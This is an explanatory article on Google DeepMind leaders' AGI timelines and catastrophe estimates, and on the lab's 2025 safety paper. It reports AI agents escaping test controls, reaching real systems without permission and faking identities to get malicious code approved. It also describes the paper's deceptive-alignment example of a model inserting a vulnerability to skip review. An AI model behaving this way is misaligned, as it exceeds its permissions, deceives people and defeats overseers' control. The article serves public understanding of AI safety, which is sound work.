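# What Google DeepMind's leaders have said about whether the arrival of AGI will go well

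## Who speaks for DeepMind, what they mean by AGI and when they expect it

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It develops the Gemini models, and since 2010 its stated goal has been artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, have long held that AGI could bring enormous good but could also end in catastrophe. How seriously to take either claim depends on what they count as AGI and how soon they expect it, and they differ on both points more than one might expect of colleagues.

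### From start-up to Alphabet

Legg and Hassabis met in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. They founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, according to a 2023 TIME profile of Legg. In a conversation at Stanford in May 2026, published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis repeated the business plan, which was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else." The plan confused the few venture capitalists who heard it, but "we really meant it," he said.

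Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and in April 2023 merged it with Google Brain, Google's other large AI research group. Google DeepMind (2023) justified the merger by the need to work "with greater speed". Legg, until then chief scientist, became chief AGI scientist. He still held that title in September 2026, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the unit as a senior vice president under Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu does not have the title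 of chief executive.

There are two accounts of why Hassabis moved. Pichai and Hassabis tied the change to AGI in their memo, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, in which Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time for "the big picture". Albergotti's (2026) sources, in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, described a scientist who got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and had been handing over the Gemini work for at least a year. Both accounts can be true, but the memo is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, since it was written to explain a personnel change to employees.

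The move also separated the people who talk most about AGI's consequences from the person who runs model development. In his own memo, excerpted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu restates the mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and then turns to the Gemini roadmap and the need for "absolute intention and velocity". In September, Hassabis and Legg gained a new outlet, the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. They direct it with James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, and Legg is its managing editor. Constantin noted that the institute tells readers its pieces "should not be read as Google's official view." The founders' statements are therefore good evidence of their own views but somewhat weaker evidence of what Google will do.

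### What counts as AGI

Hassabis has defined AGI consistently. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that DeepMind had always understood AGI as a system "capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can." The institute's launch essay, which he signed with Legg and Manyika, uses nearly the same wording and takes the human brain as the standard.

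The word "all" makes this a high bar, because it covers what the best human minds have done as well as what most people do. Hassabis's favourite illustration is his "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala (2026) described in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. To pass, a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that an AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board", whereas the models of early 2025 were very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others.

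Legg distinguishes two levels of AGI, with artificial superintelligence beyond them. He described them in a December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, which The Decoder summarised in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the entire human range, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Hassabis's definition of AGI therefore roughly matches Legg's "full AGI".

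Legg also proposed a test for whether a system has reached the minimal level. The system must first pass a broad suite of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system must then spend months looking for an ordinary task it fails, without finding one.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper uses a third standard, "Exceptional AGI", which means a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults across many kinds of mental work. This standard requires much more skill than minimal AGI, but only on a wide range of tasks, while the founders require all of them.

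Suppose a system outperforms 99 in 100 trained professionals at programming, contract law, medical diagnosis, accounting and a few hundred other desk jobs, but loses track of which cup hides the ball in a ten-second video. On a natural reading, it is an Exceptional AGI. It isn't even a minimal AGI by Legg's test, because most people can follow the ball and his search teams would find the gap quickly. It also fails Hassabis's requirement that abilities be even. A system that does everything exactly as well as an average person is a minimal AGI but meets neither of the other standards.

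This matters for safety because a system can be dangerous before it is complete. The one that can't follow the cup could still write malware better than nearly any human professional, so anyone who waits for AGI in Hassabis's sense before worrying would start too late. It also explains how Legg could tell the Financial Times in September 2026, as Constantin reported, that it was too early to say AGI had arrived. The launch essay acknowledges that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but adds that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon."

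### Legg's 2028

Legg told TIME that he first arrived at his forecast more than two decades before 2023, when he was a software engineer who had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a 2011 interview, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

On 31 December 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, and this time he described it as a curve: "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025", provided nothing crazy happened, like a nuclear war. A log-normal distribution is what results when the logarithm of a quantity follows the ordinary bell curve. It suits waiting times, because a wait can't be negative and because it allows for long delays. Two parameters fix it, μ and σ, and they relate to Legg's figures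 like this:

- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)
- mode (the single likeliest moment) = exp(μ − σ²)

Counting from the start of 2012, his mean is 16 years and his mode is 13. The ratio of the mean to the mode is 16/13 = exp(1.5σ²), so σ is about 0.37 and μ is about 2.70. The median is exp(μ), or 14.9 years, which falls at the end of 2026. The 10% and 90% points are exp(μ ± 1.28σ), or 9.3 and 24 years.

| Legg in 2011 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
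|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Blog post, worked out | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |

The two forecasts have the same centre but different widths. The middle 80% of the probability spans 32 years in the interview and about 15 in the blog post. Under the blog post's curve, human-level AI had a less than 1% chance of arriving by 2018 and a less than 1% chance of arriving after 2050. In the interview, Legg had given each a 10% chance. He called the prediction unchanged, so he probably had a firm view of the middle and only a loose one of the tails. That is a reason not to rely on the exact shape of either forecast.

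In the same post, Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt. No such system existed by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption images, chat and control a robot arm, followed in 2022, so Legg was a few years early in predicting something most of the field was not trying to build.

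In 2023 Legg told TIME that he had not changed his mind, and he gave a similar date, around 2028, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. In the December 2025 interview he again put the odds at 50% by 2028, but this time for minimal AGI. He put full AGI three to six years after that, which would mean about 2031 to 2034.

Keeping the same date for that long is a stronger claim than it looks. By December 2025, about 43% of the probability under the 2011 curve lay in years that had already passed without AGI. Removing those years and rescaling the rest moves the median to the middle of 2030, but Legg stayed at 2028. Either the progress he had seen offset the years without AGI, or the thing he was predicting had become somewhat easier. It's hard to tell which, because "human-level", a term Legg himself complained about, was vague in 2011.

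### Hassabis's moving window

Hassabis has never published a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive. He gives ranges in interviews, and these have moved both earlier and later. In May 2023 he already thought human-level AI might be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz it was three to five years away, so 2028 to 2030. He said AI still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to come up with new scientific conjectures instead of proving existing ones.

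By December 2025, he had moved his estimate later, to between 2030 and 2035. "I think we're like 5 to 10 years away," he said on stage in San Francisco, as quoted in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*. He thought making existing models bigger was necessary, but suspected that one or two more big breakthroughs would also be needed. These would be on the level of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

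Five months later, Hassabis's forecast had moved closer. Closing Google's developer conference in May 2026, he said people would look back and realise they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". At Stanford that week, the university's president, Jonathan Levin, asked him what he had meant. Hassabis used "singularity" for the era around the arrival of AGI, "effectively" a new human era, though many writers use it for a runaway explosion of machine intelligence. He expected AGI itself in 2030, plus or minus a year. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he still said around 2030, but with 2029 now possible.

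He had changed his mind mostly because of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. He told Levin that agents had become "genuinely useful" in people's work that year and that several things he had expected later were coming together. "It's not any one thing," he said. He told Axios he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path, and he described "soft self-improvement," in which coding agents were making engineers much more productive, though systems were not yet getting better on their own. His argument in May was that the existing path was working better than he had thought, and he cited no breakthrough of the kind he had called for in December.

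Hassabis told Axios that he had picked terms that were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to feel more urgency. That is a reason to give the dates more weight than the metaphor, though it doesn't make the forecast insincere.

Hassabis's later statements are shorter and mostly vaguer. In a July 2026 essay he wrote of "a few short years" and a "precious window before AGI arrives", a phrase TechRadar used in the headline of *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. In August he described AGI as "close at hand". In October he gave numbers again, in a Wall Street Journal profile that Kanchwala summarised. He estimated two to three years (late 2028 to late 2029) and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

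That has been true since December 2025, with the far end of his range moving about six years closer by October 2026. It is less clear over a longer period, because the October 2026 window has hardly moved from the one he gave in January 2025 and sits almost entirely inside it. Outlets also disagree about the figures he gave in early 2026, as Kanchwala noted.

The order of the founders' forecasts has since reversed. Hassabis now expects the full human range by about 2029, while Legg's last published figures put it in the early 2030s. Those figures are a year old, and Legg may have changed his forecast too.

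Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would become "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years, so between early 2027 and early 2028, according to Kanchwala. That is about a year or two earlier than Hassabis's forecast. Amodei's standard is easier to meet in one way, because it allows exceptions among both people and tasks, but harder in another, because AI must outperform people rather than match them. Amodei's company also sells AI, whereas the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had less of a commercial stake in 2023. According to TIME, they dropped their earlier doubts that year and predicted human-level AI in five to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043. Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts are near the early end of that range.

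### Why the date matters

The sooner AGI arrives, the less time there is for the work that would make it go well. In 2023 Legg, who led DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI, told TIME he thought there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful systems behave as their makers intend. He also gives even odds that AGI will arrive by 2028. If the two events were independent, the chance of reaching 2028 with AGI and without a solution would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%.

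They aren't independent, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research, though it may also give the researchers better tools. The 15% is also the chance of having an unsolved problem, not the chance of extinction, for which Legg's estimate is much vaguer. Still, the calculation shows why a few years matter. If AGI came in 2035 and the safety work stayed on its old schedule, most of that 15% should go away.

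Hassabis is more worried that the rest of society won't be ready in time. He said at Stanford that society doesn't "have long to prepare" and that the economists he talks to remain sceptical. He also remarked that a regulation from two years ago would already be "like ancient history". If his October estimate is right, any rule that governments adopt now will be at least two years old when AGI arrives.

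He would have preferred AGI to arrive later. He told Levin that if he had a magic wand, he would have built it in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with the best minds checking each step. AGI might then have come ten years later, but he thought the delay would have done little harm, because specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, could have delivered medical benefits in the meantime. He said commercial competition after the success of chatbots made this impossible. When Amodei called in September 2026 for frontier laboratories to slow their releases without pausing them, Legg told the Financial Times, according to Constantin, that the idea was "worth considering".

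## How likely they think a catastrophe is

The only odds of extinction that either founder seems to have given publicly are Legg's, from a 2011 interview on the blogging site LessWrong, and he didn't trust them much. TIME cited the same interview for his estimate of an even chance of AGI by 2028. The interviewer, Alexander Kruel, put similar questions to 37 experts, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*.

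### Legg's 5% to 50%

Kruel asked Legg for the probability of "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI", where "negative" meant human extinction and "extremely negative" meant human suffering. Legg said the answer depended on definitions. He thought humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he saw "a big difference" between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

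He considered prolonged suffering "quite unlikely". A superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently", he wrote, and he didn't expect anyone to design one to maximise suffering. These reasons don't rule out prolonged suffering caused by a machine that has some use for people, or by a government that uses one to oppress them.

Legg also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. Kruel had asked him to assume that nobody did anything to reduce the risks. Legg's view was still unusual among the experts Kruel questioned, most of whom apparently found extinction from human-level AI implausible. Their median date for a 50% chance of such AI was 2035, seven years after his.

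Legg's range is a conditional probability. It applies only if human-level AI arrives, and only to the year that follows. To get an overall chance, one has to multiply it by the chance that AGI arrives. Taking even odds of AGI by some date:

- low end: 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%
- high end: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

So the chance that AGI arrives by that date and humanity dies out within a year of its arrival is between 1 in 40 and 1 in 4.

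Legg's estimate covers only extinction, so it leaves out a disaster that kills a billion people. It also leaves out AGI that arrives after the date, which could be just as dangerous. Extinction could take longer than a year, and Legg's other answers suggest it might. He expected the human team that built the first human-level system to scale it up well beyond human ability, and he thought the machine was likely to improve itself only after that. He wrote that this last stage "could be very fast, could be impossible." If it took five years, most of the danger would fall outside the one-year window.

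It is also unclear which question Legg was answering. Kruel asked about "badly done" AI, while Legg wrote only of human-level AI. If Legg's range assumes that the AI is badly done, the calculation needs a third factor, the probability that it will be. His 2023 estimate of a 30% chance that the safety problem would still be unsolved by 2028 is a rough substitute, and multiplying by it lowers the result to between 0.75% and 7.5%. This combines opinions given twelve years apart, so it only shows how much the result depends on the wording.

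Legg does not seem to have published a newer figure for extinction.

### The 2023 statement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence for experts and public figures to sign. It called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Legg signed it, as did Lila Ibrahim (then Google DeepMind's chief operating officer), the DeepMind researchers David Silver and Ian Goodfellow, and James Manyika of Google. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Kavukcuoglu is not among the prominent signatories on the Center's page, but he may not have been asked.

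The sentence contains no probability or date, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. But to sign in good faith, a person has to believe more than that AI has some chance of ending humanity. A nearby gamma-ray burst has some chance of doing that too, and nobody proposes making gamma-ray bursts a global priority. The person has to think that the risk from AI is big enough, and that people can reduce it enough, to deserve the kind of attention that governments give to nuclear war.

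### "Non-zero"

Hassabis has refused to give a number since at least early 2024, when the hosts of the Hard Fork podcast asked for his p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction. He pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of the field, disagreed about the danger, and took this to mean that nobody knew. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he called it "nonsense" to put a probability on the risk, but said he knew it was "non-zero". He hoped to have a better answer in five years, which would be early 2029, within the period when he now expects AGI.

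Hassabis explained more fully why he wouldn't give a number in July 2025, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). A number "would imply a level of precision that is not there," he said. He didn't know what the technology would be able to do, how fast it would take off or how controllable it would be. Some of the problems might turn out easier than people thought, and others harder. But he went a little further than he had in 2024, calling the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible," which he found "pretty sobering."

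He therefore favoured a policy of "cautious optimism". He said the stakes were huge in both directions, and that he would be "really worried for humanity" if nothing like AI were coming, given climate change, ageing and scarce resources. He also wanted perhaps ten times as much research into defining and reducing the dangers.

Hassabis used "non-zero" again in December 2025, at the San Francisco summit where he put AGI five to ten years away, but he also talked about nearer dangers. He told Axios that a cyberattack on energy or water systems by people using AI was "probably almost already happening now," though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI. He was also concerned about autonomous agents that deviate from the goals their makers set, and he called the possibility of such systems getting past their guardrails non-zero. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike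 Allen* summarizes the interview and applies the word to p(doom) as a whole.

Getting past a guardrail is very different from causing a catastrophe, since an agent can get past one and do nothing worse than send an embarrassing email. By the autumn of 2026, agents at several companies had already got past their guardrails.

Ibrahim, now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave a similar answer in August 2026. "It's not zero," she said of the odds of extinction, according to Royle's (2026) *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...*. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." She thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk, and said the pandemic had reminded people that they don't always see catastrophes coming. She was just as unwilling to endorse Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, because she doesn't think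 anyone can predict the future.

Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory and is in charge of building its models, seems to have said almost nothing in public about the odds. OODA Loop's *Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu turning abstract AI thinking into user friendly products* is about Gemini 3 and Google's competition with OpenAI. He may well have a view of the danger, but outsiders know less about it than about his predecessor's.

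### What the word leaves open

A usable probability needs a number, an event, a time window and any conditions attached, while a claim that something is possible needs only the event. The comparison below includes two statements from outside DeepMind. Amodei's figure comes from Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) and Hinton's from Royle.

| Speaker | Event | Window | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Human extinction | A year from human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
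| Hinton | Human extinction | Three decades | 10% to 20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Hassabis, July 2025 | Civilisation destroys itself | None | "Non-zero", "probably non-negligible" |
| Ibrahim, 2026 | Human extinction from AI | None | "Not zero" |

A "non-zero" chance could be one in a million or one in two. It could even be less than 10⁻²⁰, which is how one person, asked a question much like Kruel's, estimated the chance of extinction from badly done AGI. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-two chance means four billion. Someone could reasonably build AGI as fast as possible if they believed the first figure, but should want everyone to stop if they believed the second. They could answer "non-zero" in either case, so a listener can't tell from that answer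 which figure they believe.

"Non-zero" doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe is, so people end up judging by tone. The term sounds moderate when Hassabis uses it. But when Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that AI could destroy humanity, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that they had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of it within a decade, and said the warning "shook the world".

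His defence is that no method supports a more exact estimate. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because they have records of millions of houses, but no comparable records exist for civilisations building AGI. Modelling the process would require knowing the things Hassabis listed as unknown. The published estimates also support him somewhat, since they refer to different events over different periods. Amodei told his interviewer that he hated the term p(doom), but gave a figure of 25%.

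But AGI has never arrived before either, and in May 2026 Hassabis still predicted that it would arrive in 2030, give or take a year. He could fairly say that he is less sure about extinction than about timelines, because a date rests on trends that people can measure and he'll find out before long whether he was right. But that isn't much of a reason to say only "non-zero", because a person who is very unsure can give a very wide range. Legg gave a range of 5% to 50%, which is too wide to plan a budget with but, unlike "non-zero", rules out a chance as small as one in a million.

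Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and worries a good deal about extinction, made a similar objection in 2024. He did not think Hassabis's answer was "the right way to handle probabilities in your own head," but conceded that it was plausibly smart public relations, given how people react to a number. He was also disappointed that Hassabis had cited the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun without saying whose arguments were better. I think he is right about that last point, because when experts disagree, the next step should be to weigh their arguments.

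The other defence is that nobody needs a precise figure, because even a small chance of an enormous loss justifies action. According to TeamDay's summary, Hassabis argued in December 2025 that if the risk is non-zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that." The arithmetic mostly supports this. If the chance of extinction is one in a million and a research programme would halve it, the programme would save 4,000 lives in expectation. A government willing to pay $5 million to save a life should therefore be willing to spend $20 billion on it.

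If the risk were 10⁻²⁰, the same calculation would give less than a billionth of one life, and the argument would fail. The argument works only if the risk is above some minimum, so "probably non-negligible" matters more to his case than "definitely non-zero". It also addresses only whether to fund safety research. Whether to build AGI at the present speed is a harder question, and the answer depends heavily on whether the risk is closer to one in a million or one in two.

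### The Dublin warning

On 14 October 2026 Hassabis told an AI summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents by AI agents were "early warning shots". Today's systems "aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major," he said, as quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He said they could become major "looking into next year and the next couple years" if companies and governments didn't do more to secure the systems. CR Hoy's *Presidente de Google DeepMind* (2026), an AFP report, gave the period as one or two years and included the same condition. This warning is a weaker claim than a prediction that major incidents will happen.

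He had several incidents to draw on. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal security test had broken through the controls separating them from the internet and entered parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *谷歌首席科学家警告* (Liu, 2026) recounts that Anthropic found Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations without permission during tests. One model invented online identities and tried to manipulate people into approving malicious code. Google said in September that a Gemini model had used public information and guessed credentials to hack three companies during a test (The National, *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test*, 2026).

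Hassabis said in Dublin that developers should probably test new models offline first, in isolated environments called sandboxes. He had recommended hardened sandboxes to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2024, when he thought dangerous behaviour might become an issue in a few years. When Patel asked what would make him halt a model's training, Hassabis said one trigger might be a system that lied about defying instructions, and that ideally developers would then "pause and get to the bottom of why it was doing those things". Anthropic's model, which faked identities to get malicious code approved, came uncomfortably close to that, but the offline testing Hassabis suggested in Dublin is a milder response than a pause.

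In the speech, he gave a time period for the risk, which he had never done when calling it "non-zero". He also shifted his emphasis from what people might do with AI to what AI might do itself. In December he had described attacks on infrastructure by bad actors as the most obvious danger, and he had told Fridman that misuse and loss of control "operate over different timescales". In an interview with Axios in May 2026, he was still calling agents a "practice run" for AGI. By October, agents had caused real break-ins, and he was treating them as a danger for the next year or two.

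He still gave no probability, and a major hack is far less serious than extinction. The incidents are better evidence about future hacks than about p(doom), because one would expect clumsy break-ins at this stage whether or not developers eventually learn to control their systems. The incidents might even help if they frighten people into working on that control. In 2011, though, Legg worried that growing alarm could itself start an arms race, with companies and governments panicking in secret, and Hassabis had told Axios (2025) that AI gets harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race.

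The warning will also be hard to judge, because Hassabis can say that the industry did enough work if nothing major happens by the end of 2028, or too little if something does. The period in which he expects AGI will have begun by then.

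## Severe harm as a reason to prepare: the 2025 safety paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (April 2025), sets out Google DeepMind's technical plan for avoiding a catastrophe. Legg is one of the 30 authors but not a listed core contributor, and Hassabis is not an author. Shah and colleagues call the paper a research agenda, "a roadmap rather than a solution", because many of the problems in it are still open.

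The paper gives no probability of catastrophe, not even one as vague as Hassabis's "non-zero". Shah and colleagues use the word "plausible" for possibilities worth planning for. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and that AI will speed up AI research, leading to runaway progress. Someone could call either outcome plausible whether they gave it a 10% or a 60% chance.

### Why waiting fails

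For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour an approach they call "observe and mitigate", in which a company releases a technology in stages, watches for harm and fixes what went wrong. They warn that premature rules can backfire, and point to airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

This approach only works if people can recover from the first accident. The paper defines severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and after one it is too late to start learning. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had the same problem when they worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule it out by calculation, because testing a bomb could have caused the disaster they feared.

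But acting early means acting on little evidence, and researchers may spend years on a safeguard that turns out to be unworkable or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They compromise by starting work now on dangers that would come from AI abilities they can already foresee, and deferring the rest until there is more evidence, which is safe only if that evidence arrives before the danger.

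The 2025 safety paper deliberately leaves the threshold for severe harm open. A harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, doesn't count. Existential risks clearly do, since they would permanently destroy humanity. Its position is that society, rather than Google DeepMind, should decide the cases in between.

Google DeepMind has to decide what counts as severe harm whenever it decides whether a model needs extra safeguards, though it would be strange for a company to announce how many deaths it considers severe. Suppose a model could help criminals shut down a country's hospitals for a week. The company must guard against this before the first attack if it counts as severe harm, but otherwise may wait and see. The definition doesn't settle whether it counts. Outside reviewers found the same problem in a related DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe,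 which did not concretely specify the threshold of severe harm for the setting under discussion, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

### Five assumptions

The plan depends on five assumptions about how AI will develop, and some of them matter much more than others.

**The current paradigm continues.** Developers keep improving AI through learning and search, using more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The computing power behind the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Shah and colleagues cite an analysis that found that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. If progress stalls instead, much of their research would be unnecessary, but most of the danger would also go away. If a different kind of AI replaces the current one, they would have to "fundamentally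 reconsider" the plan.

**There is no human ceiling.** The best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, which gives the program an expected win rate of 98.8%. People can't reliably grade work that far above their own level, so the plan uses AI systems to help them. If AI stopped at human level, people would need this help less, and the plan would merely be more cautious than necessary.

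**Timelines are uncertain.** Shah and colleagues think Exceptional AGI, the 99th-percentile standard, could plausibly arrive before 2030. They don't trust forecasts much, with some reason. In surveys of AI researchers, the date for an even chance of machines outdoing human workers at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Shah and colleagues therefore concentrate on "anytime" measures, which developers can add to current training at short notice. If AGI is decades away, they will have passed over slower work, such as formal mathematical methods, that might have given stronger guarantees.

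**Progress may accelerate.** If it does, safety researchers will need AI to do much of their work, and the plan may fail if AI turns out to be far better at making models more capable than at making them safe. Shah and colleagues expect capabilities and safety research to speed up at similar rates for now, because both involve tasks like running experiments and building datasets. Safety researchers will have more time if progress doesn't accelerate.

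**Abilities grow without large jumps.** The paper's most important assumption, which it calls approximate continuity, is that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, though possibly very fast in calendar time. The researchers looked for tasks on which models had gone from guessing to above 90% in one step and found only a few. One was a set of mathematical word problems, on which GPT-3 made the jump after a more than tenfold increase in training compute. If the assumption is false, tests on today's models reveal little about future ones, and a danger the researchers had put off addressing could arrive before anyone has a defence. They acknowledge one difficult case, in which outsiders discover a technique that suddenly makes an already released model much more capable.

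### Whether the loop speeds up

Shah and colleagues take their model of acceleration from growth economics:

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β) I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as the easy ones run out, and a larger λ means that extra effort produces more progress.

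Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. More efficient software then amounts to more researchers, so I = cA. Substituting this in gives:

dA/dt = θc^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each time A doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | If the first takes 12 months, the eleventh takes |
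|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | About 13% less time | 3 months |
| 1 | 1 | The same time | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 1 | About 15% more time | 48 months |

A fairly small difference in λ leads to very different outcomes. In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, and A reaches infinity in a little under eight years. In practice, something outside the model stops the growth before then. In the bottom row, AI still does all the research and keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

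The outcome depends on whether λ/β is above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where a study cited by Shah and colleagues estimated the ratio at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That suggests a fizzle, but 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. In four other areas of software, the median estimate was above 1, but not statistically significantly so. These estimates support calling a ratio above 1 "plausible", but not much more than that.

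The model also leaves out the experiments that AI research needs, which use scarce computing power, so it is too optimistic about speed. But it is too conservative in leaving out the world's growing supply of chips.

### Four routes to harm

The paper groups dangers by what drives them, because a defence against a malicious person differs from a defence against a malicious machine.

- **Misuse:** a hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure.
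- **Misalignment:** a system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it knows they are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities until people have lost control, and no single person or system is at fault.

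Shah and colleagues worry most about a kind of misalignment called deceptive alignment. In their example, developers train a system to write software and reward it whenever its changes go live. The system learns the goal of getting its changes live, which differs slightly from the goal of writing good code. Nobody notices the difference while human reviewers are checking closely. Later the developers trust the system more and check less, so it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

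The 2025 safety paper says that capable models are very likely to learn to plan ahead, and that flawed rewards are "very common and hard to avoid". Its least certain claim is that training would produce unwanted long-term goals, which it rates anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible". This is the closest it comes to giving odds.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already handles human ones, and because a single mistake will rarely harm all of humanity. They acknowledge exceptions in military uses and in research that might accidentally invent something terrible. They leave out structural risks because these require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone. That is fair, but it leaves out the race between companies, which Hassabis blames for making AI harder to keep safe.

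They also defer two more speculative dangers. Superintelligence would have abilities that nobody can yet specify, so they hope to approach it in steps, with each generation of aligned AI helping to align the next. The other danger is goal drift, in which a model's goals could shift as it changes its own concepts while reasoning, which might undo its safety training. They consider early-2025 models too weak at learning and reasoning on the fly for goal drift to be a near-term problem.

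The plan has several layers of defence against the dangers it covers. To prevent misuse, developers test a model for dangerous abilities. If they find any, they train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor its users, restrict access and protect the model from theft. To prevent misalignment, they use AI to help people judge the model's behaviour, and train it on the cases where it is most likely to go wrong. In case this fails, they also treat the model like an untrusted employee, with limited permissions and constant monitoring. Outside testers and internal "red teams" then try to break the defences.

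Google DeepMind applies the paper's approach to misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of dangerous ability. The framework's third version, released in September 2025, after the paper, added harmful manipulation as a risk and addressed misaligned models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct them or shut them down.

### Benefits and governance

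Shah and colleagues say they want to reduce the risks of AGI because they believe its benefits outweigh them, "provided appropriate precautionary measures are taken". They expect AGI to raise living standards, speed up science and make expert knowledge widely available. They cite an estimate that raising living standards worldwide to a respectable rich-country level would be worth $13,500 trillion. They point out that never building AGI would be perfectly safe, but would mean giving up these benefits.

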